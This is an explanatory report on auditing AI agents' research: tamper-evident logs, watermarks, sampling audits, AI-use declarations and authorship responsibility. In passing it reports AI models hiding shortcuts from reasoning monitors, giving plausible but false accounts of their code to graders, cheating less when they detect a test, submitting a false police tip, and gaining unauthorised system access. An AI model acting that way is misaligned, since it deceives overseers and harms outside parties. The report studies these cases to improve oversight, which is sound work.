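The second code was 57, the remainder when 8,690 (10 × 69 + 8,000) is divided by 97. Changing 8,000 to 11,000 makes that code 50, which changes the last code from 95 to 25. Deleting the second entry would also change the last code, to 21. The toy code is easy to cheat, since 8,097 records would also give 57. A real hash is far longer, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

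The chain protects the log only if someone who doesn't control the file holds the last code. A person who controls the file can change the entry, recalculate every code after it and present a consistent log. If a journal had received the code 95 when the work ended, the altered log's last code would not match it. The journal doesn't need to see the log until a dispute arises.

Even then, the chain can't show what was missing or false from the start. If the agent never logged a failed run, there is no entry for the codes to protect. If the agent wrote 11,000 when it first made the entry, the codes would be 69, 50 and 25 from the beginning, and every check would pass. Someone could also leave out the newest entries without being noticed if nobody has kept the later code, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own.

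The same limits apply to the chained entries in Bansal and Gangwani's CreditMap and to Git's commits. Git AI's notes are less protected because someone can edit a note without changing the commit it belongs to.

### Evidence from outside the project

**Digital signatures** link an entry to whoever controls a secret key. The signer's software combines the key with the entry's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the entry hasn't changed since it was signed. A commit trailer offers no such proof. But a signature identifies only a key, so if an agent runs on the researcher's laptop and can use the researcher's key, its commits will carry a valid signature from the researcher. Each agent should have its own key, and approvals should require a key that no agent can use. A signature also doesn't show that an entry is accurate, since a person can sign a false one.

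**Independent time stamps** show that a record existed by a certain time. The laboratory sends a hash of the record to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the text. This would stop a researcher from backdating a plan written after seeing the results. The stamp doesn't show when the recorded events happened. Someone could also get stamps for two versions of a plan and later reveal only the one that worked, unless the service or the laboratory keeps a list of everything submitted. A researcher has at most a day to rewrite an entry if the laboratory stamps the last hash every evening, but has the whole project if it stamps only at publication.

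**Logs held by the model provider** are a separate copy of the prompts and responses that the researcher can't easily edit. Comparing them with the researcher's own log can reveal missing or altered entries. If the researcher's log contains 40 sessions and the provider's contains 52, the other 12 need explaining. However, the provider can record only what passes through its own model, so its log won't show what the researcher typed into the file afterwards and may not show what happened when the code ran. The provider may also have deleted the sessions by the time someone finds an error, and it has no log if the researcher ran a downloaded model. A journal that wants to rely on this evidence should have the author export it before publication, preferably with the provider's signature.

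#### Watermarks in edited text

A text watermark puts the evidence in the wording itself. In one common design, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", with a new division at every position. The model then slightly favours green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count them. For a text of *n* tokens with *g* green ones, the test statistic is

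*z* = (2*g* − *n*) / √*n*.

About half the tokens in human text should be green, which gives a *z* near zero. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 5.7, and a human text has less than a one in 100 million chance of scoring that high.

Editing weakens this quickly. Suppose a researcher replaces half of the 200 tokens at random. The new tokens are green only half of the time. A surviving token also loses its mark if the token before it has changed, because that changes the division into green and red. Only about a quarter of the tokens keep their mark, so the expected number of green ones falls from 140 to 110 and *z* falls to 1.4. About 9% of human texts would score at least that high, so the result is useless as evidence against an author.

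Longer texts make a watermark easier to detect, because *z* grows with the square root of the length. Real editing also tends to leave whole phrases intact, which preserves more of the watermark than random replacement would. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, and the detector then needed 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Since 800 tokens is several paragraphs, a detector may find a watermark in an edited paper without identifying which sentences the model wrote. The experiment is three years old, and the result depends on the strength of the watermark and the kind of editing.

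Watermarks work less well in code because there are fewer ways to write it. There are only a few sensible ways to write the line that removes duplicate patient records, for example, so the model has little room to favour green tokens. The model's developer must also add the watermark and let investigators test for it, and people who run a downloaded model can usually leave it out. Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence that a particular model produced some of the wording, but not finding one shows very little, as with commit markers.

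### False entries and a model's written reasoning

Agents write much of the record of their own work, so a laboratory needs to know how far it can trust what they write. Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and an investigator may treat this text as a running account of the work because it looks like one.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. According to the main figures, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became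 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. If those features of the solutions fairly indicate the number of shortcuts, there were about four times as many shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning at the end as at the start.

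In a comparable Google run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from one small run and may not apply to other models. But even at the start, before the penalty had much effect, the model didn't mention about one shortcut in nine. Written reasoning can therefore help locate a problem, but if it doesn't mention an action, an investigator shouldn't conclude that the agent didn't take it.

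An agent's description of its finished work can also be wrong. A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes tests of whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on programming tasks. An automated grader marked some attempts as cheating, but on a quick reading the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. On a closer reading, the numbers the model claimed to use were slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The post calls its findings very tentative because they came from a couple of days' work, but comparing an agent's statements with its files is a sound way to check them.

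This kind of check is often quick. If the log for the filter case shows 11,000 remaining records, counting the rows in the output file takes seconds. An entry about a reason or a judgement, such as "the researcher approved this rule", is harder to check because there may be no file to compare it with. Asking the agent again isn't an independent check, since its answer is more generated text. The researcher's reply in the original conversation and the researcher's own recollection are better evidence.

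### Records that nobody reads

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

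Anthropic included the submission of a sensitive form among the cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company considers the impact of these cases minimal and notified each government agency involved. A log of the session would presumably have shown, on the day it happened, that a form went to a police website. But a log doesn't alert anyone by itself, and by October, an accurate log could help explain the tip, but it was too late to withdraw it promptly.

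*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four better-documented incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI systems, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident from January, so the evidence had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised it.

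Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. People could not have done this review alone, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work for one person.

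Finding all four known incidents again is a good sign, though four cases make a small test. The search also looked for a particular kind of problem. A faulty data filter needs no internet access, so the first scan would have missed it. If the reviewing model makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews, it may accept an error that a person would question. Automatic reading is most useful for problems that someone has already described, such as "report any step that removes more than 10% of the records".

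A laboratory can test whether people read its records by planting a harmless error, such as an impossible date in a log entry, and measuring how long someone takes to report it. The laboratory should keep a sealed list of the planted errors so it can remove them all before anyone uses the data. A note of who opened a log is weaker evidence, because someone can open a log without reading it. Asking what the reader did about an unusual entry is more informative.

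### A sampling audit

Few laboratories can check every entry, but they can check a sample against evidence that the project team doesn't control. An audit might work like this:

1. **Draw the sample after the work is finished.** Someone outside the team should choose the entries at random from ordinary work.
2. **Go from the log to the files.** For each sampled entry, the auditor opens the file or reruns the code and compares the result. This finds false entries.
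3. **Go from the files to the log.** The auditor picks results in the paper, commits and jobs on the cluster, and looks for the entry behind each one. This finds missing entries.
4. **Compare with outside copies.** The provider's logs and any hashes held elsewhere can reveal alterations as well as omissions.
5. **Interview the researcher.** The auditor asks how a sampled decision came about before showing the log, so that the answer isn't just a reading of it.

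If an agent can recognise which sessions are tests, an audit of those sessions might give too favourable a picture of its everyday work. In one test, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line telling it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

In the filter case, the comparison might turn up the following:

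| Source | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Log | "Removed duplicates, 8,000 records left" |
| Output file | 8,000 rows, but many of the removed records have different visit dates |
| Provider's log | The agent proposed matching records by patient number, and the researcher never replied to that point |
| Interview | The researcher believed that each patient had only one record |

The number in the log is correct, and the chain of hashes would be intact. The error is in the word "duplicates", and only the output file reveals it. The researcher's mistaken belief about the data appears in no file and is known only from the interview. That belief suggests an honest error, but the auditor should still ask why losing a third of the records didn't prompt a check.

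The size of the sample determines what the audit can find. If a share *p* of the entries in a large log is wrong, the chance that *n* random entries include at least one wrong one is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If 5% of entries are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 79% chance of catching at least one, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. If 1% are wrong, a 95% chance requires a sample of 299. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong entry they see, which is optimistic for an entry like the one in the table.

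Random sampling can estimate how reliable a log is overall, but it will probably miss a single serious mistake. If only one of a log's 1,000 entries concerns how the data were filtered, a random sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every entry where an error could change the main result, including every step that drops or alters data, and sample from the rest. If the sample reveals a false or missing entry, the auditor should next check other work from the same agent, software version or week, since the same cause may have affected those entries too.

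## Declaring AI use and naming who answers for the work

Few papers will get an audit like this, so most readers depend on what the authors say about their use of AI. Journals and conferences want to know how the authors used it and who will answer for the result. Nearly all agree that a person must answer for the work, but they differ widely on what authors have to declare.

### Current rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets four conditions for authorship in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*. An author must have:

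1. contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data
2. drafted the paper or reviewed it critically
3. approved the final version
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that any question about its accuracy or integrity leads to an investigation and an answer.

Authors should also be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part. ICMJE doesn't allow AI systems to be authors because they can't answer for whether a paper is accurate, sound and original.

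ICMJE tells journals to require a declaration of AI use at submission. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, and AI work on data collection, analysis or figures goes in the methods section, where the agent's filter would belong. ICMJE (2026) asks for the tool's name and purpose in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section it added in January. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to declare AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

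Some publishers ask for more. The policy in *AI and authorship* requires the tool's name, version and provider, the dates of use and the tasks. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, updated its rules in August 2026. The updated rules require specific declarations where they apply and ban the use of AI to generate references or opinion pieces, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) notes that authors are still responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit. The medical publisher JMIR (2023) changed its policy in October 2026 and now publishes authors' answers to a separate question about generative AI.

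Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences have rules on declaring AI use. Most of these conferences borrow from the policies of four professional societies, none of which specifies which details a declaration should contain. Work on a global standard has not settled the matter either. The International Science Council (2026) lists as open questions which uses authors should declare, whether declarations should be compulsory, and how to signal responsibility.

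### Can a system that cannot answer be an author?

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend the ban on AI authors, arguing that an author must be able to bear moral responsibility for the work and that current AI systems cannot. On their account, someone is morally responsible for an action if they caused it, had a duty concerning it and are a moral agent, meaning a being that understands its duties and is motivated to act on them. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop isn't morally responsible for the damage, but the parent who should have been watching may be. In research, the AI agent is like the child and the scientist is like the parent. An author must also consent to publication, and Resnik and colleagues argue that only a moral agent can give valid consent.

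The case against AI authors doesn't depend on how demanding the standard for moral agency is. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers set a lower standard, but a journal still can't make a model correct a paper or bear any consequences for an error, whatever the model understands. AI agents also have no careers or reputations to lose, as Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*.

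Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, questions whether authors really have to be responsible for a whole paper. In a large medical study, the person who analysed the data may not understand the hypothesis, and there may be nobody who can vouch for every part. If journals applied ICMJE's fourth condition strictly, they would have to exclude many people as well as AI systems. Levy considers three ways out:

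- Journals could drop responsibility as a condition, which might make some AI systems authors.
- They could enforce it strictly, which would leave many important papers without any author.
- They could require each author to answer only for their own contribution.

Requiring people to answer for their own part would change current practice least. It would still exclude AI systems, because they can't answer even for their own part.

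ICMJE's wording also allows a weaker reading, which only requires an author to make sure that someone investigates any question about the paper. Levy objects that a coordinator who took no part in the research could do this. But the other three conditions already require authors to have taken part, so the weaker reading seems workable. In the filter case, the researcher would have to get the filter examined and the paper corrected, even if they could not explain every line of code.

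A paper that an agent produced almost alone is a harder case for the ban. The agent can't meet the fourth condition, and the person who set it to work may not meet the first, so the paper has no eligible author. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should contribute more, preferably from the start, for example by auditing the data or reproducing an experiment. More human work would probably improve the paper, but a journal may still receive a paper whose human contributor has done too little. The journal could then name that person as the one who answers for the paper without crediting them with the research.

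### AI as first author at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper and allowed people as co-authors. Its organisers describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). The conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three language models reviewed each complete paper, and human experts reviewed the 79 with the highest scores. The committee accepted 48 papers, all of which listed an AI model as first author.

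These papers don't show that an AI system can answer for research. In 56% of the complete submissions, an automated check flagged at least one reference that might not exist, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that human co-authors need to check references carefully. Listing the model as first author showed readers which author had done most of the work, but a declaration can show this without making the model an author.

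The conference also asked authors to report AI's share of the work at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. For each stage, they chose one of four bands (up to 5%, 5–50%, 50–95%, or at least 95%). Authors chose the top band at all four stages for 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers tended to involve people more.

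That conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The 14.9% is about seven papers. If the accepted papers had the same rate as the submissions, there would have been about 11, and a shortfall of four could easily be chance. The difference also nearly disappears with a lower threshold. Authors reported that AI did at least half of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

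The bands are weak evidence in any case, because authors can count the AI share in different ways. In the filter case, the researcher could honestly choose any of three bands for designing and carrying out the experiments:

| What the researcher counts | Agent's share | Band |
|---|---:|---|
| Requirements introduced | 25% | 5–50% |
| Lines of code written | 90% | 50–95% |
| Experiments run | 100% | At least 95% |

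Bianchi and colleagues don't report checking the authors' answers against logs. Authors at a conference for AI-led research also had a reason to overstate the AI share, whereas authors at an ordinary journal have a reason to understate it. The bands are wide, so a paper with an AI share of 51% falls in the same band as one with 94%. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist. A checklist would be more informative than a yes-or-no question, especially if authors had to say what they counted.

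### How often AI use goes undeclared

Several studies have counted how many papers include a statement about AI. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) summarises He and Bu's 2026 study of published journal articles. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1% of the articles published since 2023 explicitly declared using AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined papers from two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers all 152 new papers that appeared on arXiv in two fields of mathematics over five days.

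| Papers | Share with a statement about AI |
|---|---:|
| Journal articles, first quarter of 2025 | 0.43% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |
| Mathematics papers, September 2026 | 44% |

None of these figures gives the rate of undeclared use, because the authors of a paper without a statement may not have used AI. If a share *u* of papers used AI and a share *d* declared it, then

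share of AI use that is undeclared = 1 − *d*/*u*.

Suppose only one journal article in ten involved AI in early 2025. Since 0.43% of all articles declared AI use, about 96% of the articles that involved AI didn't declare it. The gap is so large that almost any plausible rate of AI use gives a similar answer. However, some authors may have used AI only in ways their journal didn't require them to declare.

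The share of AI use that went undeclared is much less certain for the mathematics papers. Fifty-three of them declared that AI had helped with the mathematics, and 85 had no statement. The undeclared share could be anywhere from zero, if none of those 85 used AI for the mathematics, to 62%, if all of them did. De Bie, who suspects that the declared figure is too low, wrote to every paper's authors and received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement, so at least some of the omissions were probably due to oversight or habit. Some refused to name the model they had used.

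A declaration can also leave out the most important uses. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Authors may use AI mostly for editing, but the statements aren't enough to confirm this. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It declared that the model had improved the language and played no part in the ideas, methods or analysis. That may be true of some of those papers, but their authors evidently weren't describing their own work in any detail.

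### Should detailed declarations be compulsory?

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed declarations of AI use. The essay draws on Kretschmer's experience reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of these a positive score after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another submission came from authors who admitted they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it could get past the reviewers and planned to train their paper-writing model on the reviews.

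SODA already required a declaration, but Kretschmer says the rule was too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. This is evidence of a serious problem and shows that requiring a declaration isn't enough to solve it.

Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues against compulsory declarations, while admitting to requiring them from students. Turner objects that only honest authors end up having to explain themselves, because dishonest ones can leave the declaration blank. Detectors don't solve this, since they can't identify an argument that an author took from a model and then wrote up personally. Turner also expects a declaration to make reviewers suspicious before they have read the paper. Above all, a declaration doesn't help anyone check whether the results support the conclusions.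 Turner cites an editorial by Harlan Krumholz, the editor of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC), explaining why JACC does not require AI declarations and leaves responsibility with the authors.

The evidence on whether declarations create suspicion is mixed. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 members of the US public judged research less favourably if a scientist had delegated part of it to a language model instead of a PhD student. The participants did not know whether anyone had checked the model's work. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a study of research summaries in which a missing declaration made readers speculate about who had written the text, while a declaration increased their trust. A declaration that also describes the checking may therefore harm an honest author less than Turner fears.

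The best reply to Turner on enforcement is that research has many rules that are difficult to enforce. Resnik and colleagues point out that journals have always struggled to detect ghostwriters, but this didn't make ghostwriting acceptable. A detailed rule also makes dishonesty riskier, because editors can punish a specific lie more easily than an omission. The SODA authors who hadn't read their paper could stay vague about AI, but a form with a question about who checked each proof would have forced them to admit that nobody had or tell a specific lie. Declaring AI use in advance can also protect an honest author if a detector later flags the paper.

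Turner's side can reasonably reply that a declaration wouldn't have exposed the empty proofs at SODA. Reviewers would have found them by reading the proofs, and they have less time for that when they must also read long declarations. More detailed forms may also produce more detailed boilerplate, like the statement in those 95 papers.

The two sides disagree more about AI use in writing than in research. Turner and Krumholz both say that AI used to conduct research belongs in the methods section, so they too would want the paper to mention the agent's filter. They reject a general duty to declare AI use, which would also cover help with sentences and structure. The sensible compromise is to require detail wherever AI could have changed a result and to make declaring language editing optional. This would spare honest authors most of the burden and focus declarations on information a reviewer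 can use.

Whether AI use must be declared should depend on its effect on the results, not on the type of task. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to declare AI use for various tasks, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02, cleaning a dataset 3.24 and writing or editing code 2.96. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making declarations compulsory only for tasks that score at least 3.5. Under that rule, the researcher in the filter case wouldn't have to mention the filter, even though it changed the main result.

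### Naming a person for each AI contribution

A declaration of AI use doesn't tell a journal whom to ask about a particular part. Mo proposes what may be called responsibility mapping, in which standards specify the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. This extends ICMJE's existing rule that authors should know which colleague is responsible for which part. Mo leaves the procedure open, but a workable version might have four steps:

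1. The authors list each AI contribution that could affect a result, such as a filter, a statistical test or a proof.
2. They give each one to a named person who has the skill to check it.
3. That person writes down what they checked, how, and what they left unchecked.
4. One author answers for the paper as a whole, including any gaps between the parts.

The last step is necessary because two people can each check their own part correctly and still miss an error. One author may confirm that the filter removes every repeated patient number, and another that the statistical test is right for the filtered data, while neither asks whether one patient can have several valid records.

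A single author's map contains only one name, but that person still has to state what they checked. The map helps more on a large team, because it keeps twenty authors from each assuming that someone else looked at the filter.

Agents can produce more than any named person can read. Mo gives the example of an agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight, and proposes three levels of checking. Software would check everything for consistency, people would inspect random samples and anything unusual, and the most important claims would get a full human review. A responsibility map should state which level each contribution received, because otherwise a signature looks the same whether it follows a full review or a check of a 1% sample. Mo also acknowledges that detailed attribution takes up researchers' time and that heavy documentation could disadvantage poorly funded groups. Mapping only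 the contributions that could change a result would limit this burden.

### Authorial warrant

A named person may check that code runs without knowing whether its results support the paper's claims. Mirończuk uses the term "authorial warrant" for an author's ability to understand, justify and defend the claims in their part of a paper. An author with warrant has their own grounds for a claim, beyond the model's output. They don't have to be able to produce the result from scratch. For example, an author who couldn't have written a data filter can still have warrant if they know what it does, why it is right for the data, and which tests support it.

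The need for warrant depends on what the author delegates. Formatting references is routine, because it doesn't normally affect the author's judgement about the research. Mirończuk calls it "cognitive delegation" when an author uses a model's output as a basis for choosing a method, interpreting data or justifying a claim. The same task can be either. Writing the filter was routine if the researcher had specified the rule for duplicates, but cognitive delegation if they accepted whatever rule the agent picked. Cognitive delegation is acceptable if the author evaluates the choice appropriately. For code, Mirończuk recommends review, tests and comparison with reference data.

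A declaration can't establish warrant. The statement "I used a model to clean the data" may be accurate even if its author doesn't know what the cleaning did. Mirończuk thinks authors show warrant better when they have to reconstruct their reasoning, for instance in reply to a reviewer, but admits that nobody has tested this empirically.

In the filter case, the researcher believed that each patient had only one record, so they could have defended the filter fluently and sensibly by saying that a second record with the same number must be a copy. That might have satisfied a reviewer who asked only for reasons. It would have been better to ask how the researcher knew that each patient had one record, since answering would have meant looking at the data.

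Mathematics has an even stricter tradition. According to *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a statement by a group of mathematicians, authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. But AI systems can now produce arguments that the person prompting them cannot understand or verify. If a proof-checking program confirms such an argument, the author has good grounds for saying that the theorem is true but may be unable to explain why. In that case, their declaration should claim only that the theorem is true.

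### A declaration for the filter case

Mohapatra and Pruthi offer a template in which authors list the tasks they used AI for, describe how they reviewed the output and take responsibility for the final content. In one of their examples of a review, two authors verified the code and tested it for correctness. This example is better than most current statements, but it omits the authors' names and what they tested.

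Suppose the researcher in the filter case is called Joan Pike. Using the facts from the earlier sections, Pike could have written this:

> An AI agent (name and exact version) wrote 3,600 of the 4,000 lines of code, ran all 12 experiments and drafted much of the text. Joan Pike chose the question, approved the plan and edited the text. The agent wrote the filter that removed duplicates and chose to treat records with the same patient number as duplicates. The filter reduced the data from 12,000 records to 8,000. Pike checked it by reading ten of the remaining records, but nobody reviewed the rule or looked at the records it removed. Pike answers for the whole paper and will investigate any reported error. The journal can ask Pike for the code and the agent's log.

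The second paragraph is uncomfortable to write, which is part of its value. A reviewer reading it would probably ask why a third of the records were gone, and Pike might well have asked the same question before submitting.

The paragraph also reveals that Pike's check could hardly have worked. The filter's mistake was to discard valid records, so there was little to see in the ones it kept. Reading ten of the removed records would have taken about the same effort. If even a quarter of the removed records were valid, the chance that ten chosen at random would include at least one is

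1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

After finding and fixing the mistake, Pike could have written a much stronger declaration: "Joan Pike compared 50 randomly chosen removed records with the records the filter kept, and each was an exact copy." Like any declaration, this could still be false, but it names the person and the method, so anyone with the data can repeat the check.

### When the signer had no real chance to check

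A record that names a person for each AI contribution could become a list of people to blame. Resnik and colleagues argue that if an AI agent fabricates data or plagiarises, the scientist who used it should be morally responsible and may also face legal consequences. They recognise that this may seem punitive, since a senior scientist isn't usually fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They reply that someone must be responsible, and an AI agent, unlike a student, can't be.

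This reply confuses answering for a paper with being to blame for its errors, which a journal can treat separately. The journal can require Pike to explain the error, correct the paper and tell the people who relied on it, whether or not Pike did anything wrong. That is enough to ensure that someone answers for the paper. It would be unfair to also blame Pike for an error that Pike had no realistic way of finding.

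If the head of a laboratory gives a junior researcher 40,000 lines of an agent's code at one o'clock and asks for a signature by five, the researcher would have to read almost three lines per second to get through it all. If they sign a statement that they checked the code, they are at fault for making a false statement. But most of the blame for any error they missed belongs to the head of the laboratory, who set an impossible task and could have postponed the submission.

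A person who signs for a check can fairly be blamed only if they had the data, code and logs, enough skill and time to examine them, and the authority to stop the paper. The laboratory should record whether the person met these conditions when it assigns the check, because this will be hard to reconstruct after an error is found. The form also needs a "not checked" option. Without one, a person under pressure can only refuse to sign or claim a check they didn't do, and most junior researchers will find it hard to refuse.

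The same conditions matter when judging misconduct. Resnik and colleagues have argued that doing research with AI without reviewing its output is reckless, which can be enough for a finding of misconduct under US rules. They also say institutions need clearer guidance on the difference between recklessness and negligence. Pike reviewed something, though badly, which looks more like negligence. Someone who publishes results as checked, knowing that the laboratory's agents produce far more than its staff can review, is closer to recklessness, even if another person's name is on the form.

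If nobody can check a result properly, the paper should say so next to that result, and whoever decided to publish it should answer for that decision.

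## Tracing errors when AI does most of the research

A statement that AI wrote part of a paper is most informative when readers could not have guessed it. Once agents do most of the work, it is more useful for an investigator to know which model made an error, in which run and from which inputs, and who checked the result.

### Why the human-or-AI label loses value

Information theory gives a limit on how much the label can reveal. If AI wrote a share *p* of the lines in a project, finding out whether a person or an AI system wrote a given line provides, on average,

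*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information.

| AI share of lines | Most the label can reveal per line |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 98% | 0.14 bits |

Real labels provide less information than this, because some are wrong and neighbouring lines usually have the same author. The decline occurs because, when AI's share is 98%, someone who guesses "AI" every time will be right about 98 lines in 100 without opening the record.

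When a person typed only one line in 50, a "human" label carries 5.6 bits of information and an "AI" label only 0.03. The labels can therefore help an investigator find the few lines that a person typed, but they hardly narrow the search for an error in the rest.

Other facts about the same lines can greatly narrow the search for an error's source. If agents wrote the code in 64 sessions of equal length, each line's session number carries 6 bits of information and narrows the search from 64 conversations to one. Investigators can also use the session to find the instruction behind the line, the model version to find other work that may have the same fault, the inputs to find the data, and the checker's name to find someone who can answer questions.

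### Recalling everything that depends on the filter

A research team can trace a faulty step the way a carmaker recalls a faulty brake part, by finding every place it was used, whoever put it there. In the filter case, Joan Pike would start by searching the project's record for the filter, including any copies the agent pasted into other scripts. Suppose she finds one script, which ran once and produced one file of 8,000 records.

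Pike would then check which experiments depend on that file. Three of the 12 read it directly, and two more use output from those three. The other seven don't depend on it. The five affected experiments support two of the paper's claims.

| Experiment | Link to the filter | Claim it supports | What to do |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reads the filtered file | None | Rerun |
| 4 | Reads the filtered file | Main result | Rerun |
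| 5 | Reads the filtered file | Main result | Rerun |
| 7 | Uses the model trained in experiment 4 | Main result | Rerun after experiment 4 |
| 9 | Uses the cutoff chosen in experiment 2 | Secondary result | Rerun only if the cutoff changes |

Without the links, Pike might have skipped experiment 2, which supports no claim of its own, even though the secondary result depends on its cutoff. If the corrected data give the same cutoff, experiment 9's inputs have not changed and its result can stand. A search only for experiments that read the filtered file would have missed experiments 7 and 9, and the secondary result with them. Meanwhile, Pike can warn readers about two specific claims instead of casting doubt on the whole paper.

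The search can miss an affected result if the record is missing a link. Four links connect the filter to the secondary result: filter to file, file to experiment 2, experiment 2 to experiment 9, and experiment 9 to the claim. If the record contains 90% of the true links and the gaps are random, the chance that it contains all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Long chains of experiments therefore need a more complete record than short ones to be traced as reliably.

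Some links run through decisions rather than files. If the agent had abandoned a line of research because experiment 5 looked unpromising, the faulty filter would have influenced that choice too. Pike could find this only if the record of the decision included the result that prompted it.

### Recalling a model version

Suppose the agent's provider announces a year later that one version of its model often mistook valid records for duplicates. The filter would then be one example of a wider fault, and the search for errors would have to start from the model.

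Suppose that Pike's laboratory ran 400 agent sessions that year, 120 of them with the faulty version, and that a quarter of the sessions with each version removed duplicates from data. The laboratory would have to check the 30 sessions in which the faulty version removed duplicates. If its records gave only the product's name, it would have to check all 100 sessions that removed duplicates. If they labeled the work only as "AI", it would have to check all 400.

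Unlike a faulty part, a faulty model may make the mistake in some sessions and not in others. Someone can check each of the 30 sessions by looking at a few of the records it removed, so rerunning them all would be wasteful. If six sessions used a wrong rule, the laboratory would trace the later work that used their output, as with the filter. It should not use the faulty version of the model to do the checking.

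The faulty version may also have done jobs besides writing code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that agents may come to design the measures that later research tries to improve. A flaw in such a measure would affect every study that used it, including studies by people or other models. The search should therefore cover the code the faulty version wrote, the measures it designed and the work it approved.

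### When the reviewer is the same model as the author

Suppose a second copy of the same model had reviewed Pike's filter before publication. If the model tends to treat a repeated patient number as a sign of a duplicate, the second copy would probably have accepted the rule for the same reason the first one wrote it, and the log would still show a completed review.

Suppose a model makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 data-cleaning steps. A reviewer that catches 90% of them leaves five. If the model reviews its own work, and catches 90% of others' mistakes but only 40% of its own, it leaves 30. A second review by the same model may barely reduce that number, because the remaining mistakes are the ones it tends to miss.

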